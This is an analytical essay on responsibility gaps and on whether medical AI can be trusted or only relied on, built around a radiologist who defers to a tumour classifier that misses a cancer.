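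A believer in responsibility gaps could argue that the allergy is a poor comparison, because the radiologist's system takes over a judgement that a doctor used to make and answer for, and a drug does not. This difference is real, but laboratory tests also replaced judgements that doctors once made at the bedside, and we manage to assign responsibility for those.

Sparrow and Hatherley predict that doctors will have a duty to defer wherever machines get better results, which raises a more awkward problem. If the radiologist had a duty to defer to the system, it is odd to say that he is responsible for acting on its output. He can still explain what he did, but he had no acceptable alternative.

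*“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) defends the existence of gaps against this kind of argument. Huzeyfe Demirtas had compared a soldier who deploys AI to one who shoots an arrow, arguing that a soldier who took all reasonable precautions is not responsible if the arrow kills the wrong person. Champagne replies that an autonomous machine makes its own decisions, whereas an arrow can only go astray. Champagne's preferred comparison is the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys, any of which might decide to go somewhere else.

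But Champagne also says that only autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that nobody has yet built a robot with it. A tumour classifier is much more like the arrow, so Champagne's argument gives no reason to reject Sparrow and Hatherley's view in the radiologist's case.

According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List suggests that we might close the gap by treating some AI systems like organisations and attributing a form of moral and legal responsibility to them. Whatever its merits for other systems, this would do little for the patient's family, since a classifier cannot apologise, pay compensation or reform itself.

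### What would be bad about a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) leaves open the possibility of gaps and asks when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. He defines a gap as a case in which it would be unjust to blame anyone for what an autonomous system does, because the system is autonomous.

Königs first points out that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what could go wrong cannot predict or control what it does, but she is obviously to blame if it injures bystanders. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone involved took due care. But people who take due care with ordinary machines are not usually to blame for accidents either. Königs asks what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

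The radiologist's conduct does not seem to be an example, because we would judge him the same way if he had deferred to a laboratory test with the same record. The developer may be a better candidate. A company that knew that one in 200 of its infusion pumps failed, and sold them without trying to find out why, would be careless. The developer of a neural network might be blameless for selling it with a similar error rate and no explanation of the errors, because nobody can find one. Opacity does seem to excuse the developer's failure to explain the errors, but the developer would still have to show that the benefits justified selling the system in that state.

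Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that this could happen only if gaps protected careless people, and that they don't. A developer who skips the tests still deserves blame, and it would be just to punish him or make him pay. Königs is right about what the developer deserves, but punishment will deter him only if someone can find out what he did. Champagne notes that we normally infer negligence from a harmful malfunction, and that this becomes difficult when nobody can connect the malfunction to anything the manufacturer did. A family can learn very little from one missed tumour about whether the testing was adequate, and would need the test records to find out.

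Champagne's main argument is that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, so it would be a contradiction to say that one exists but is not a problem. This doesn't settle much, because Königs had already said in a footnote that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, then his claim is that there are no gaps.

The patient's family might also object that it is disrespectful for someone to die with nobody responsible. Sparrow said this about enemies killed by autonomous weapons. Königs replies that we can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing people. He thinks the same reply works outside war. In a hospital, it would mean that missing fewer cancers shows patients more respect than having someone to blame for each missed cancer.

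Even if that is so, the family may want to know what happened, whether it could happen again, and who will pay for the consequences. Lang and colleagues worry that if such deaths are mere misfortunes, victims have no moral right to compensation, but this does not follow. Königs separates blame from the moral duty to compensate and suggests that people might justly have to pay for a harm they are not responsible for. A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, which Danaher cites, similarly lists a "compensation gap" separately from a "culpability gap". The family can have a claim to answers and repair even if nobody can fairly be blamed. Königs's argument about blame does not address the wrong that remains if nobody meets that claim.

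### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors with too few ventilators had to choose which patients would get one, and any choice they made would fail someone.

People can tell themselves that such a choice was not really tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass it to someone else. Passing it to another person mostly moves the distress. Danaher's example is the moderators who look at violent and abusive posts so that other Facebook users don't have to. Delegating to a machine causes less distress because the machine feels none. But this works only if we do not then hold the doctors responsible for what the machine chose.

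He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He also recognises that organisations could use the argument as an excuse, so they should discuss openly beforehand whether a choice is really tragic. Insurance funds could compensate people who suffer serious and unexpected harm.

Lang and colleagues observe that the radiologist's choice was not tragic in this sense, although its outcome was. There was a correct answer about the tumour, and a biopsy would probably have found it, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a gap here. It applies better to the earlier decision about how many needless biopsies to accept to catch one more cancer. But the developer and the hospital make that decision without time pressure and with money at stake, and they don't seem to need protection from distress.

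Even when discussing ventilators, Danaher focuses mainly on the people who decide which patients get one. He says we might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it makes delegation easier to bear. The family of a patient who did not get a ventilator would then have no one to explain why, which might make their loss harder.

### Do the two sides mean the same thing?

Giubilini thinks the two sides have different kinds of responsibility in mind. People who say there is no gap because the doctor remains responsible must mean that he is answerable or accountable, and he can be both without deserving blame.

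By assumption, the system gives the patient a better chance of a correct diagnosis than the doctor does. To argue that someone should still be responsible for more than an explanation, people who believe in a gap must show that doctors have some stricter duty that deferring to the system does not fulfil. Giubilini suggests that it might be a duty to guarantee a minimum chance of a correct diagnosis. Meeting it might take more time and money, in which case that duty would fall on the health system rather than on the individual doctor.

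Di Nucci can therefore say that the radiologist is responsible, and Lang and colleagues that he is not to blame, without contradicting each other. Lang and colleagues want him to answer for his decision, and propose that he and others voluntarily take on responsibility for the rest. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

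But not all critics redefine responsibility as answerability. Sparrow and Hatherley are talking about blame when they say that there may be no wrongdoing and therefore no gap. Tigard, as Danaher summarises him, argues similarly that there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human, and that if we cannot, the demand that someone be responsible is illegitimate. These critics think that sometimes nobody is to blame, and that this is not puzzling.

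The remaining disagreement is about what patients are owed. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes responsibility for one's actions, a duty of care for certain tasks, and an obligation to justify one's conduct. She notes that the debate about AI has concentrated on the first and, to some extent, the third. The stricter duty Giubilini describes is a duty of care.

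Suppose again that a system misses 50 cancers in 10,000 "benign" results, and that radiologists strongly disagree with 400 of these results, including 20 of the missed cancers. If the hospital ordered a biopsy after every strong disagreement, it would find those 20 cancers and put 380 people through a biopsy they did not need. Someone who thinks the hospital owed its patients this precaution will blame it for the radiologist's case, while someone who thinks 380 needless biopsies are too many will say the patient was unlucky. Neither has to believe in a responsibility gap, and they would have the same disagreement about a blood test.

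Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could still say that the radiologist owed the patient something nobody could give, such as an explanation of the output. Lang and colleagues cannot easily say this, because they hold that people are obliged to do only what they can. On that principle, the radiologist had no duty to explain the output, so there is no unmet duty that could count as a gap.

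They might do better to rely, as Danaher does, on the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who thinks an obligation can survive even when it is impossible to meet. On her view, a doctor who can save only one of two patients has still failed the other. If she is right, the radiologist may have failed his patient without being to blame, and he would have something to make up for. Many philosophers reject this view, and the dispute over it is much older than AI.

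*Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) discusses a pragmatic position on which responsibility consists entirely in estimating and managing risk beforehand. On this view, there would be no decisive gap, and we would only need to compare the errors of humans with those of neural networks. The paper warns that this could lead people to treat machines more leniently than humans after a harm. A radiologist who misread a scan would have to face the patient's family, while a system's mistake might be treated as one of the expected errors. To avoid this, someone at the hospital or the company would need a duty to find out what happened and tell the family.

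## Why does Mark Ryan say that AI should be called reliable, not trustworthy?

The dispute over responsibility gaps is mostly about what developers and doctors could have known or controlled, but Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) focuses more on the word "trustworthy". Ryan, then a philosopher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He does not think that AI is responsible for anything, and part of his complaint is that the word makes it sound as if it could be.

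The paper is about AI in general. Ryan mentions medicine only in passing, for example when he says that AI used in health care should accurately predict tumours.

### The guidelines he objects to

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group said trustworthiness should cover the designers and organisations behind AI, the social and technical systems around it, and the technology itself. It acknowledged that people don't usually call machines trustworthy, but wanted to apply the word to AI anyway. Ryan accepts trusting designers and organisations, but objects to including the technology.

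At least one member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, agreed with him. Metzinger wrote that week that "trustworthy AI" was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints part of his article, in which he also calls the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

The word "trustworthy" has since entered European law. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* quotes Article 1 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, where one stated aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds that policymakers around the world have adopted the same goal without agreeing on what it means.

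### What trust requires

Ryan sorts philosophers' views of trust into three accounts. Suppose a patient trusts her surgeon. On the *rational* account, she has weighed the evidence, such as his complication rate, and predicts that he will operate well. His motives do not matter. On the *affective* account, she expects him to act out of goodwill towards her and because he knows she is counting on him. On the *normative* account, she expects him to do what he ought to do because he is committed to their relationship, and she can blame him if he doesn't.

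Ryan breaks trust down into five components. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. A also expects B to have a certain kind of motive, and may feel betrayed if B lets A down. The accounts of trust differ over motive and betrayal.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it? |
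|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive | Does not matter | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan thinks that people can have confidence in AI, even if many do not yet. He cites a survey in which half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful of AI, but points out that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Confidence is separate from competence. A friend's enthusiasm might convince you that he will climb Everest with you, although you know that he is nowhere near fit enough. Making AI competent is mostly an engineering problem, and engineers often solve those. Medical AI clearly leaves people vulnerable, including those who never chose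 to use it, such as a patient who does not know that software has read her scan.

All these components come in degrees, and Ryan says that a relationship must have "many" of them to count as trust. A doctor's dependence on an AI system can have three of the five. To conclude that nobody can trust AI at all, Ryan has to show that betrayal and motive are essential, and he spends much of the paper on them.

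### Betrayal and disappointment

If your computer won't start, or your dog tears up the couch while you are at work, you will probably be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Ryan takes this as a sign that you were only relying on them, because we feel betrayed when those we trust let us down.

Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know this, they can predict that he will keep treating them well. They can rely on him, and he could disappoint them, but he could not betray them because they never trusted him. On the rational account, their prediction would count as trust. Ryan thinks this shows that the rational account describes reliance, not trust.

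Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust often goes beyond the evidence or falls short of it. For example, enemies who have broken earlier agreements can still sign a peace treaty. Competent people who see the same evidence should reach similar conclusions about how reliable someone is, but they may reasonably differ over whether to trust him. This distinction supports Ryan's view of clinical AI, because two radiologists who have read the same test results should roughly agree about how often a system is wrong. If one of them had more faith in the system than the results supported, we would think she had misread them.

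The philosopher Herman Tavani tests the idea on a more lifelike machine, an imagined self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. In his scenario, his wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani's trust was misplaced from the start.

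Potter's example also implies that people can hold someone responsible without having trusted him, though Ryan does not mention this. If the employer did start to harass the women, they could blame him fully even though they had never trusted him. The dead patient's family has probably never heard of the company that built the radiologist's system, so the company cannot have betrayed them, but it may still have wronged them if it tested the system badly.

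### Goodwill and obligation

On the affective account, the person you trust has to care about your interests and be moved by the fact that you are counting on them. Ryan accepts that engineers might program an AI system with something like motives and make it imitate emotions, but he argues that it cannot feel anything, so nothing it does matters to it. A program that classifies tumours does the same calculation whether or not a frightened patient is waiting for the result.

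Ryan limits this argument to narrow AI, meaning AI designed for specific tasks, because in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Ryan's paper, also titled *In AI We Trust*, suggests that the right answer to whether we can trust AI may therefore be "not yet". Many doctors now use language models that can do a wide range of tasks and write convincing expressions of concern. These models don't fit the description of narrow AI well. But Ryan's argument depends on AI lacking feelings, not on how many tasks it can do, so it should also apply to these models unless they have feelings.

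On the normative account, the person you trust must understand what you expect and be free to decide whether doing it is right. If a friend asks you to keep a secret, and you learn that he has a politician locked in his basement, you should break his trust and call the police, and you could justify this to him. The person you trust must also be "an appropriate subject of blame", a phrase that Ryan takes from Carolyn Lord, if they break your trust without a good reason. AI is not an appropriate subject of blame, so nobody can trust it in this sense either.

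That leaves only the rational account, which Ryan has already argued is reliance rather than trust. He does not conclude that people should distrust AI. A person can rely on a thermometer without trusting or distrusting it.

People say they trust machines, and some say so sincerely. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this "quasi-trust" and thinks it can arise because machines appear to us almost as social beings. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. It can mislead people about what AI can do and help companies obscure their own responsibility.

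### Trusting a network of people and machines

A patient usually depends on a hospital rather than on a machine alone, since software, radiologists, nurses and technicians all contribute to her care. Jeff Buechner and Tavani argue that we can trust mixed networks like this, including the artificial agents in them. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who observed that we often trust whole places or groups by default. In a familiar city, for example, we expect people to follow the local rules without thinking about any person in particular.

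One of their examples is an eBay auction, which involves developers, support staff and software as well as buyers and sellers. Ryan answers that users trust the company, or the people in it, to deal with fraud and run the auctions fairly. They only rely on the website to work and on the algorithms to suggest suitable products. However complicated the network is, people can trust some of its members and can only rely on others.

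Buechner and Tavani also discuss a passenger who gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline, but not any particular employee. Ryan uses this example against them, arguing that if resentment towards the airline does not have to extend to each employee, trust in an organisation does not have to extend to each piece of its software. This seems right, and it also applies to a hospital. The patient can trust the radiology department without trusting the tumour classifier, much as she trusts it without trusting the X-ray machine.

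Ryan goes further and says that when an AI system's decisions harm someone, the developers or users have breached that person's trust, because they lacked adequate procedures to prevent the harm. He gives no reason to think the procedures are always inadequate. In the radiologist's case, the developer may have tested the system thoroughly and the hospital may have introduced it carefully, and the patient would still have died.

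Philosophers are still working on network accounts, for instance in *Beyond the algorithm* and *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (2025), which criticises the Commission's framework for neglecting the social complexity of such systems.

### Keeping responsibility with people

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap also uses the claim that nobody can blame AI. Its other premise is that the developers could not control the machine, and Ryan needs an answer to that.

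Ryan begins by arguing that someone has to be held responsible when AI causes harm. He says the people who develop AI and introduce it into society should not escape responsibility just because it behaves differently from how they designed it. Any company that puts a product on the market has a social responsibility to obey the law and make sure the product does not harm people. AI may act more independently than other products, but Ryan does not see why that should release the company from this responsibility.

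He then considers what he takes to be the main argument against holding companies responsible, which is that it would make them cautious and slow progress. He is willing to accept slower progress if the caution makes products safer. He says that makers of self-driving vehicles already acknowledge responsibility and use strict quality controls in testing. He thinks this has worked fairly well, despite incidents such as the fatal Tesla Model S crash in 2016. If manufacturers could attribute crashes to the AI's own decisions, they would probably develop their vehicles faster and endanger more people.

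Ryan's best-known example is a highly automated vehicle that crashes because of a fault in its decision-making system. The manufacturer says that it has no responsibility for the accident because the vehicle was relatively autonomous. Ryan calls this absurd. He finds Matthias's position "philosophically-enticing for the AI industry" but deeply problematic for everyone else. The medical equivalent would be a developer telling the patient's family that the system had reached its "benign" result by itself.

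Ryan draws on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that if we assign responsibility to an artefact for doing what we designed it to do, we "deliberately disavow our responsibility for that design". On the normative account of trust, we can blame anyone we can trust if they let us down, so calling AI trustworthy implies that we could blame it. Ryan thinks this gives the AI a status it does not deserve and lets the people behind it disown their responsibility.

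He therefore recommends that people say "reliable AI" or drop the adjective. A machine can be reliable without having feelings or responsibility, so responsibility stays with those who develop, deploy and use it. He also says that people who work on AI ethics should put more effort into making organisations and the people in them trustworthy.

This conclusion specifies who bears the burden, but not how much each of them bears. With a fully self-driving car, the manufacturer is the obvious candidate because nobody is driving. The radiologist, however, is one of the system's users, so a developer could accept everything Ryan says about reliability and still argue that the burden belongs mainly to the radiologist.

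### Does the word divert responsibility?

Ryan makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI lacks what it would need for anyone to trust it. The second is that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. Either could be true without the other. If "trustworthy AI" is a confused phrase but everybody understands it to mean AI that works well, it may do no harm. And if some kind of trust in AI does make sense, companies might still use the word "trustworthy" to avoid blame.

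Ryan's conceptual claim is quite persuasive for tumour classifiers if we accept his view of trust. Someone who prefers the rational account can truthfully say that she trusts the classifier, and Ryan can only reply that she should use another word. *Trust in Medical AI* takes a middle position, treating trust between humans and trust in AI as separate notions with a shared core.

Ryan offers no experiment to support the causal claim, and he describes no case in which a company escaped blame because people had called its product trustworthy. He relies on Bryson's warning against assigning responsibility to a machine. But calling a machine trustworthy does that only if people understand the word in the normative sense, and a hospital manager who calls a classifier trustworthy may just mean that it makes few mistakes.

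She may also be talking indirectly about people. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public attitudes to an AI tool for use during childbirth, agrees with Ryan that only moral agents can be trustworthy and that "reliable" suits tools better, but adds that in everyday speech, calling a technology trustworthy can be a way of saying that the people and processes behind it are trustworthy. Used this way, the word would draw attention to the developers. It might even make them easier to blame, because a company that sells a "trustworthy" diagnostic system seems to have given its customers an assurance.

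The word "reliable" can also help a company avoid responsibility. A developer could say that its system was reliable, that it had published the error rate, and that the radiologist chose to rely on it. The developer in the Alabama heart-screening case reportedly escaped liability through the wording of its licence, and this did not depend on anyone thinking of the software as trustworthy or as a moral agent.

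The guidelines are awkward for Ryan's argument because the expert group called AI trustworthy and, in the same document, asked people to take responsibility for it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists accountability as the last of the guidelines' seven requirements, meaning that there must be mechanisms to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. The guidelines end with a checklist addressed mainly to developers and deployers. Ryan quotes the accountability requirement with approval in his reply to Matthias.

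Ryan could answer that far more people will see the title of the guidelines than the seventh requirement. A company might advertise "trustworthy AI" and ignore the rest. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies and the public will behave, which an analysis of the concept of trust cannot confirm.

### Blameworthy, or only liable?

Most of Ryan's answer to Matthias concerns the consequences of not holding companies responsible, such as hastier development and more dangerous products. These are good reasons to make companies pay for the harm their products cause, but they do not show that the companies deserve blame.

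A law could make the developer compensate every patient whose cancer its system missed, even if no reasonable testing could have enabled the system to find it. The developer would then have a strong incentive to improve the system, and the families would get some money. Matthias could support such a law without giving up his claim about blame.

The car manufacturer example has the same limitation. It is convincing partly because Ryan stipulates that the AI system was at fault, and partly because shrugging off an accident is offensive whoever is to blame. Suppose instead that the manufacturer had tested the vehicle exhaustively and had good evidence that it crashed much less often than human drivers. After the accident, it apologises, explains what it knows and compensates the victims, but denies that it did anything wrong. That denial would not be absurd. Like Williams's lorry driver, the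 manufacturer is answerable for the harm and should probably be liable too, but it may not be blameworthy.

Ryan has a better argument for blame in his remark that none of this is new. Companies had duties to the public long before AI, and a machine's autonomy does not excuse neglecting them, as Königs also argued. But it is unclear how much this duty covers. If companies must ensure that their products never harm anyone, no maker of drugs or diagnostic tests could comply. If they need only take reasonable care, the developer in the radiologist's case may have done so, which would leave Matthias's question unanswered.

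So Ryan's reply works better as an argument about who should answer and pay for harm than about who deserves blame. It would still rule out a response in which no one takes responsibility, and that may matter most to the family.

Ryan does not seem to have withdrawn his argument about trust, but his later work qualifies its emphasis on developers and companies. In *AI through the looking glass* (2024), he and his colleagues studied the views of 32 professionals who work on AI in food and farming. They concluded that many structural problems, such as injustice and inequality, are beyond designers' control, and that discussions of AI ethics should not focus solely on the obligations of developers and companies. Medicine has similar problems. If poorer patients rarely get scans, they will be scarce in the training data. A developer can test whether its system works for them and warn hospitals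 if it doesn't, but it cannot make the health service scan them.

### Rewriting a hospital's statement

A hospital's website might say, "Our radiologists trust our AI system to find cancer, and so can you." On Ryan's view, this is a mistake, because the radiologists can only rely on the system, not trust it. The statement also doesn't tell patients whom to approach if something goes wrong.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, trust in AI involves relying on the system to behave as we expect and trusting its developers not to exploit our confidence. A hospital that says its radiologists trust an AI system should therefore say what they expect of it and who backs that expectation. The hospital should also give evidence, because the radiologists' confidence is no use to a patient unless they have good grounds for it. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of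 AI Systems* considers a physician who believes that a program for predicting sepsis is trustworthy, and argues that this belief should be well grounded before the physician acts on the program's predictions.

In terms of reliance, and with invented figures, the statement might read:

> Our radiologists use AI software to help them read X-rays. They rely on it because it has performed well in two sets of tests. The manufacturer vouches for the first, in which about one in 200 of the software's "benign" results was wrong. Our imaging committee vouches for the second, in which it followed up 2,000 "benign" results from our own patients and found 12 missed cancers. Only 90 of those patients were under 40, so we do not know how well the software works for younger people. The radiologist who signs your report decides whether to recommend a biopsy and will explain that decision to you. If the software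 may have contributed to a mistake in your care, our medical director will investigate and tell you what we find.

This is longer and less reassuring, but someone is now responsible for each claim. If the manufacturer's tests were careless, the family can blame the manufacturer. If the committee had noticed that it had too few young patients and said nothing, the family could blame the committee. The radiologist promises to explain only his own decision, because he can't explain the software's output. The patient can still trust all of these people, and can feel betrayed if they lied to her.

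Nobody can vouch for the result on a particular patient's scan, so nobody in the statement does. The error that killed the radiologist's patient could still happen at this hospital, and perhaps nobody would be to blame, but the family would know who owed them an explanation.

It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from replacing "trust" with "rely on". If the second sentence said that the radiologists *trust* the software because it has performed well, the rest could stay as it is, and the same people would be answerable for the same things. A hospital that advertised "reliable AI" and said no more would be following Ryan's advice about vocabulary, but its patients would be no better informed. His word does have one practical advantage, which is that calling a machine reliable naturally leads people to ask how often it fails and who has checked.

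## Can medical AI be trusted after all, and does the word change who is blamed?

Ryan wrote about AI in general, but in the same year Joshua Hatherley, Sparrow's co-author, also argued that doctors and patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. Several philosophers of medicine disagree, and some define trust in ways that a tumour classifier could satisfy. Who is responsible for a missed cancer depends slightly on which definition is used.

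### What trusting a doctor involves

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares a burglar with a patient. Stan, the burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do so again next Monday. Brendan has a painful chronic illness that Dr Smith has managed for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can help. Both men make a prediction about someone, but only Brendan seems to trust that person.

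Hatherley explains the difference partly by motive, since Brendan expects Dr Smith to care about his interests, and partly by obligation. Dr Smith wrongs Brendan if she does not bother to examine him, whereas Jane does Stan no wrong by staying at home on Monday. Hatherley thinks that trust itself creates such obligations, as long as the doctor knows about it and can do what the patient wants. Because software cannot have obligations, trusting an AI system creates a responsibility for "seemingly anyone but the AI system", while trusting a clinician makes the clinician responsible. If the system misses a cancer, people hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

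He also worries about patients' trust in their doctors. Once a system is more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to give its output more weight than their own judgement. A patient who trusts a doctor is then depending largely on a system that owes the patient nothing, as the radiologist's patient was.

Mainz, in *Medical AI*, denies that trust in itself creates obligations. That seems right. An unconscious patient in an emergency department trusts nobody there, but the doctors owe him the same care as anyone else because of their role. This does little to weaken Hatherley's contrast, because doctors have a role with duties attached and software does not. A bigger difficulty is that "anyone but the AI" does not identify who is to blame. The developer, the hospital and the radiologist could all accept it and still blame each other.

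Mainz also thinks we mostly care about whether medical AI is reliable. That is probably true for a patient choosing between two diagnostic tests. After a death, the family also cares about other things, such as who will talk to them.

Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), applies Ryan's claim about responsibility to patient harm. He argues that medical AI already makes responsibility harder to assign, because many people share it and perhaps none of them has enough control. Clinicians may also be tempted to use the AI as a "moral buffer", Mary Cummings's term for a device that makes people's responsibility for their actions more ambiguous. Hatherley thinks talk of trusting AI makes this worse, because it implies that the system has motives or obligations of its own, which makes it easier for clinicians, hospitals and companies to distance themselves from the harm. He adds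 that patients who notice this will trust their doctors less.

He adds that it is "perhaps no coincidence" that AI organisations have taken such an interest in trustworthy AI. That is a suspicion, and companies may like the word "trustworthy" simply because it helps them sell software.

### Reliance with penalties attached

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, also prefer reliance to trust, but they are concerned more with the companies than with the nature of machines. British politicians and advisers had warned that a lack of public trust could hold back AI in the health service. Governments and technology companies responded with codes of ethics, most of them voluntary. Kerasidou and colleagues think this is backwards, because people cannot trust on request. People need reasons to trust, and the public had been explaining for years why it lacked them.

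Kerasidou and colleagues give the example of care.data, an English scheme from 2013 for reusing patients' general practice records in research and for other purposes. People objected to the loss of privacy and doubted that the companies involved were committed to the public good, and the scheme failed. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about losing public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues think this account leaves out that nobody took the objections seriously.

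Kerasidou and colleagues consider asking patients to depend on the goodwill of technology companies inappropriate and possibly dangerous. They would rather use laws, contracts and regulators to make the companies predictable, so that behaving well is in a company's own interest. Nobody has to feel betrayed when this kind of relationship breaks down, but people need to know who is responsible, so the rules must specify that.

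The women in Ryan's example had this sort of relationship with their sexist employer, who treated them well only because he feared the law. The same relationship is a sensible model for dealings between hospitals and software companies, since a patient cannot know whether a company means well.

Their proposal does more than Ryan's to prevent responsibility gaps, but nearly all of that effect comes from the law. A rule that determines who must investigate a missed cancer applies whether the hospital says it "trusts" a classifier or "relies on" it. Without such a rule, saying "relies on" instead of "trusts" doesn't help the patient's family.

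### Trust as no longer checking

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied that Hatherley had assumed his conclusion, because AI is bound to fail if trusting it must resemble trusting a person. They proposed "simple trust", in which a physician is willing to rely on a system without seeking more information about whether it can do the job. After enough cases, she stops revising her beliefs about how often it errs and in what way.

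*Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (Starke and Ienca, 2022) describes two further kinds of trust that Ferrario and colleagues build on this one. In "reflective trust", the physician gives up control only after assessing how reliable the system is. In "paradigmatic trust", she no longer makes that assessment because her earlier ones turned out well. The radiologist who defers is probably closest to paradigmatic trust.

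Hatherley answers with the example of a burglar, Stan, who becomes so sure of Jane's habits that he stops watching her house. By this definition, Stan has started to trust Jane, which sounds wrong.

Hatherley also defends his starting point. In 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found that people decide whether something is a lie by how closely it resembles a typical lie. Deceiving your wife to hide an affair is a more typical lie than deceiving her to keep her birthday party a surprise. Hatherley thinks that trust between people is the typical case of trust, and that relying on a classifier is too unlike it to count. But he accepts that people can extend a concept to new cases, so the disagreement is about how far to extend the concept of trust, and it is hard to see what would settle that.

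The definition keeps responsibility with people, but places all of it on the clinician. As Nickel (2022) points out in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, it treats trust as a matter of how the clinician conducts herself, so she "has only herself to blame if it proves unwise". The definition includes no expectation about the developer or the hospital, which would benefit both.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, accept the definition of trusting a system as relaxing one's checks on it, and conclude that medical schools should not teach students to trust its outputs, even in a "calibrated" way. They argue that official clearance and good published results are grounds for trusting the people and institutions that produced a system, but do not by themselves justify relying on its output for a particular patient.

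A clinician may not be able to check the output. Hanhart and Zohar cite an ethnographic study in which Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked through their disagreements with the AI. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at earlier images. A single hand X-ray offered almost none of these options. Radiologists in the other two departments either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it.

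So it would be fairer to blame some radiologists than others for not checking. The radiologist in our example had an X-ray and some health information, and he did compare the AI's output with his own reading. He had no other way to question it short of a biopsy.

Clinicians who check a model's output may also miss its worst failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff when a patient is developing sepsis. Hanhart and Zohar report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. A doctor who sees one patient at a time might never notice this pattern, but a hospital could by comparing the model's warnings with its own records. If "trust" means no longer checking, it may matter more whether the hospital trusts the model than whether the doctor does.

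### Trust as handing over a question

Nickel wants a definition of trust that has implications for the people who make and deploy AI. On his account, a clinician trusts a system when she gives it discretion, meaning she lets it answer a question she would otherwise have answered using her own judgement. She does so because she predicts that it will answer well and thinks that it ought to, given its purpose.

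Suppose a doctor used to decide which frail patients needed extra help after leaving hospital. She used a few facts from their records and what she had seen at the bedside. Now she decides mostly by a colour-coded risk score. The developers and the hospital encouraged her to hand over part of her judgement, and Nickel argues that they therefore have an obligation to her to make sure the score works. The obligation concerns the software, but the developers and the hospital bear it. If they advertised the score as reliable for her kind of ward and it isn't, they may deserve moral blame.

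The doctor has probably never met any of these people, but Nickel does not think this rules out trust. Someone quarantined at home may come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without ever seeing who it is or knowing whether it is one person or several.

Hatherley objects that an automatic pencil sharpener also ought to do what it is for, but nobody trusts one. He adds that if all the obligations belong to the developers, then the doctor trusts the developers and merely relies on the software. That would not much trouble Nickel, who deliberately leaves open whether trust in AI comes down to trust in people. Their views on blame are similar. Both think that when a doctor depends on a system, someone other than the system owes her something, though Nickel is more specific about who owes her what.

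He suggests that clinicians ask exactly which question they are handing over, whether there are good reasons to do so, whether they themselves have access to those reasons, and whether the system's authority has proper limits. The first question is useful in the radiologist's case. The system answered "Is this tumour malignant?", but the radiologist also had to decide whether a biopsy was worth its risks. If he used the classification to decide that too, he handed over more than the developer had invited him to, and he is responsible for that. If the developer had marketed the system as a way to avoid unnecessary biopsies, much more of the responsibility would be the developer's.

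Nickel's account does not remove every gap. If a system does exactly what its developer promised, errors included, nobody has broken an obligation. But using the word "trust" does not remove responsibility, because people who invite others to trust a system have more to answer for, which is nearly the opposite of what Ryan fears.

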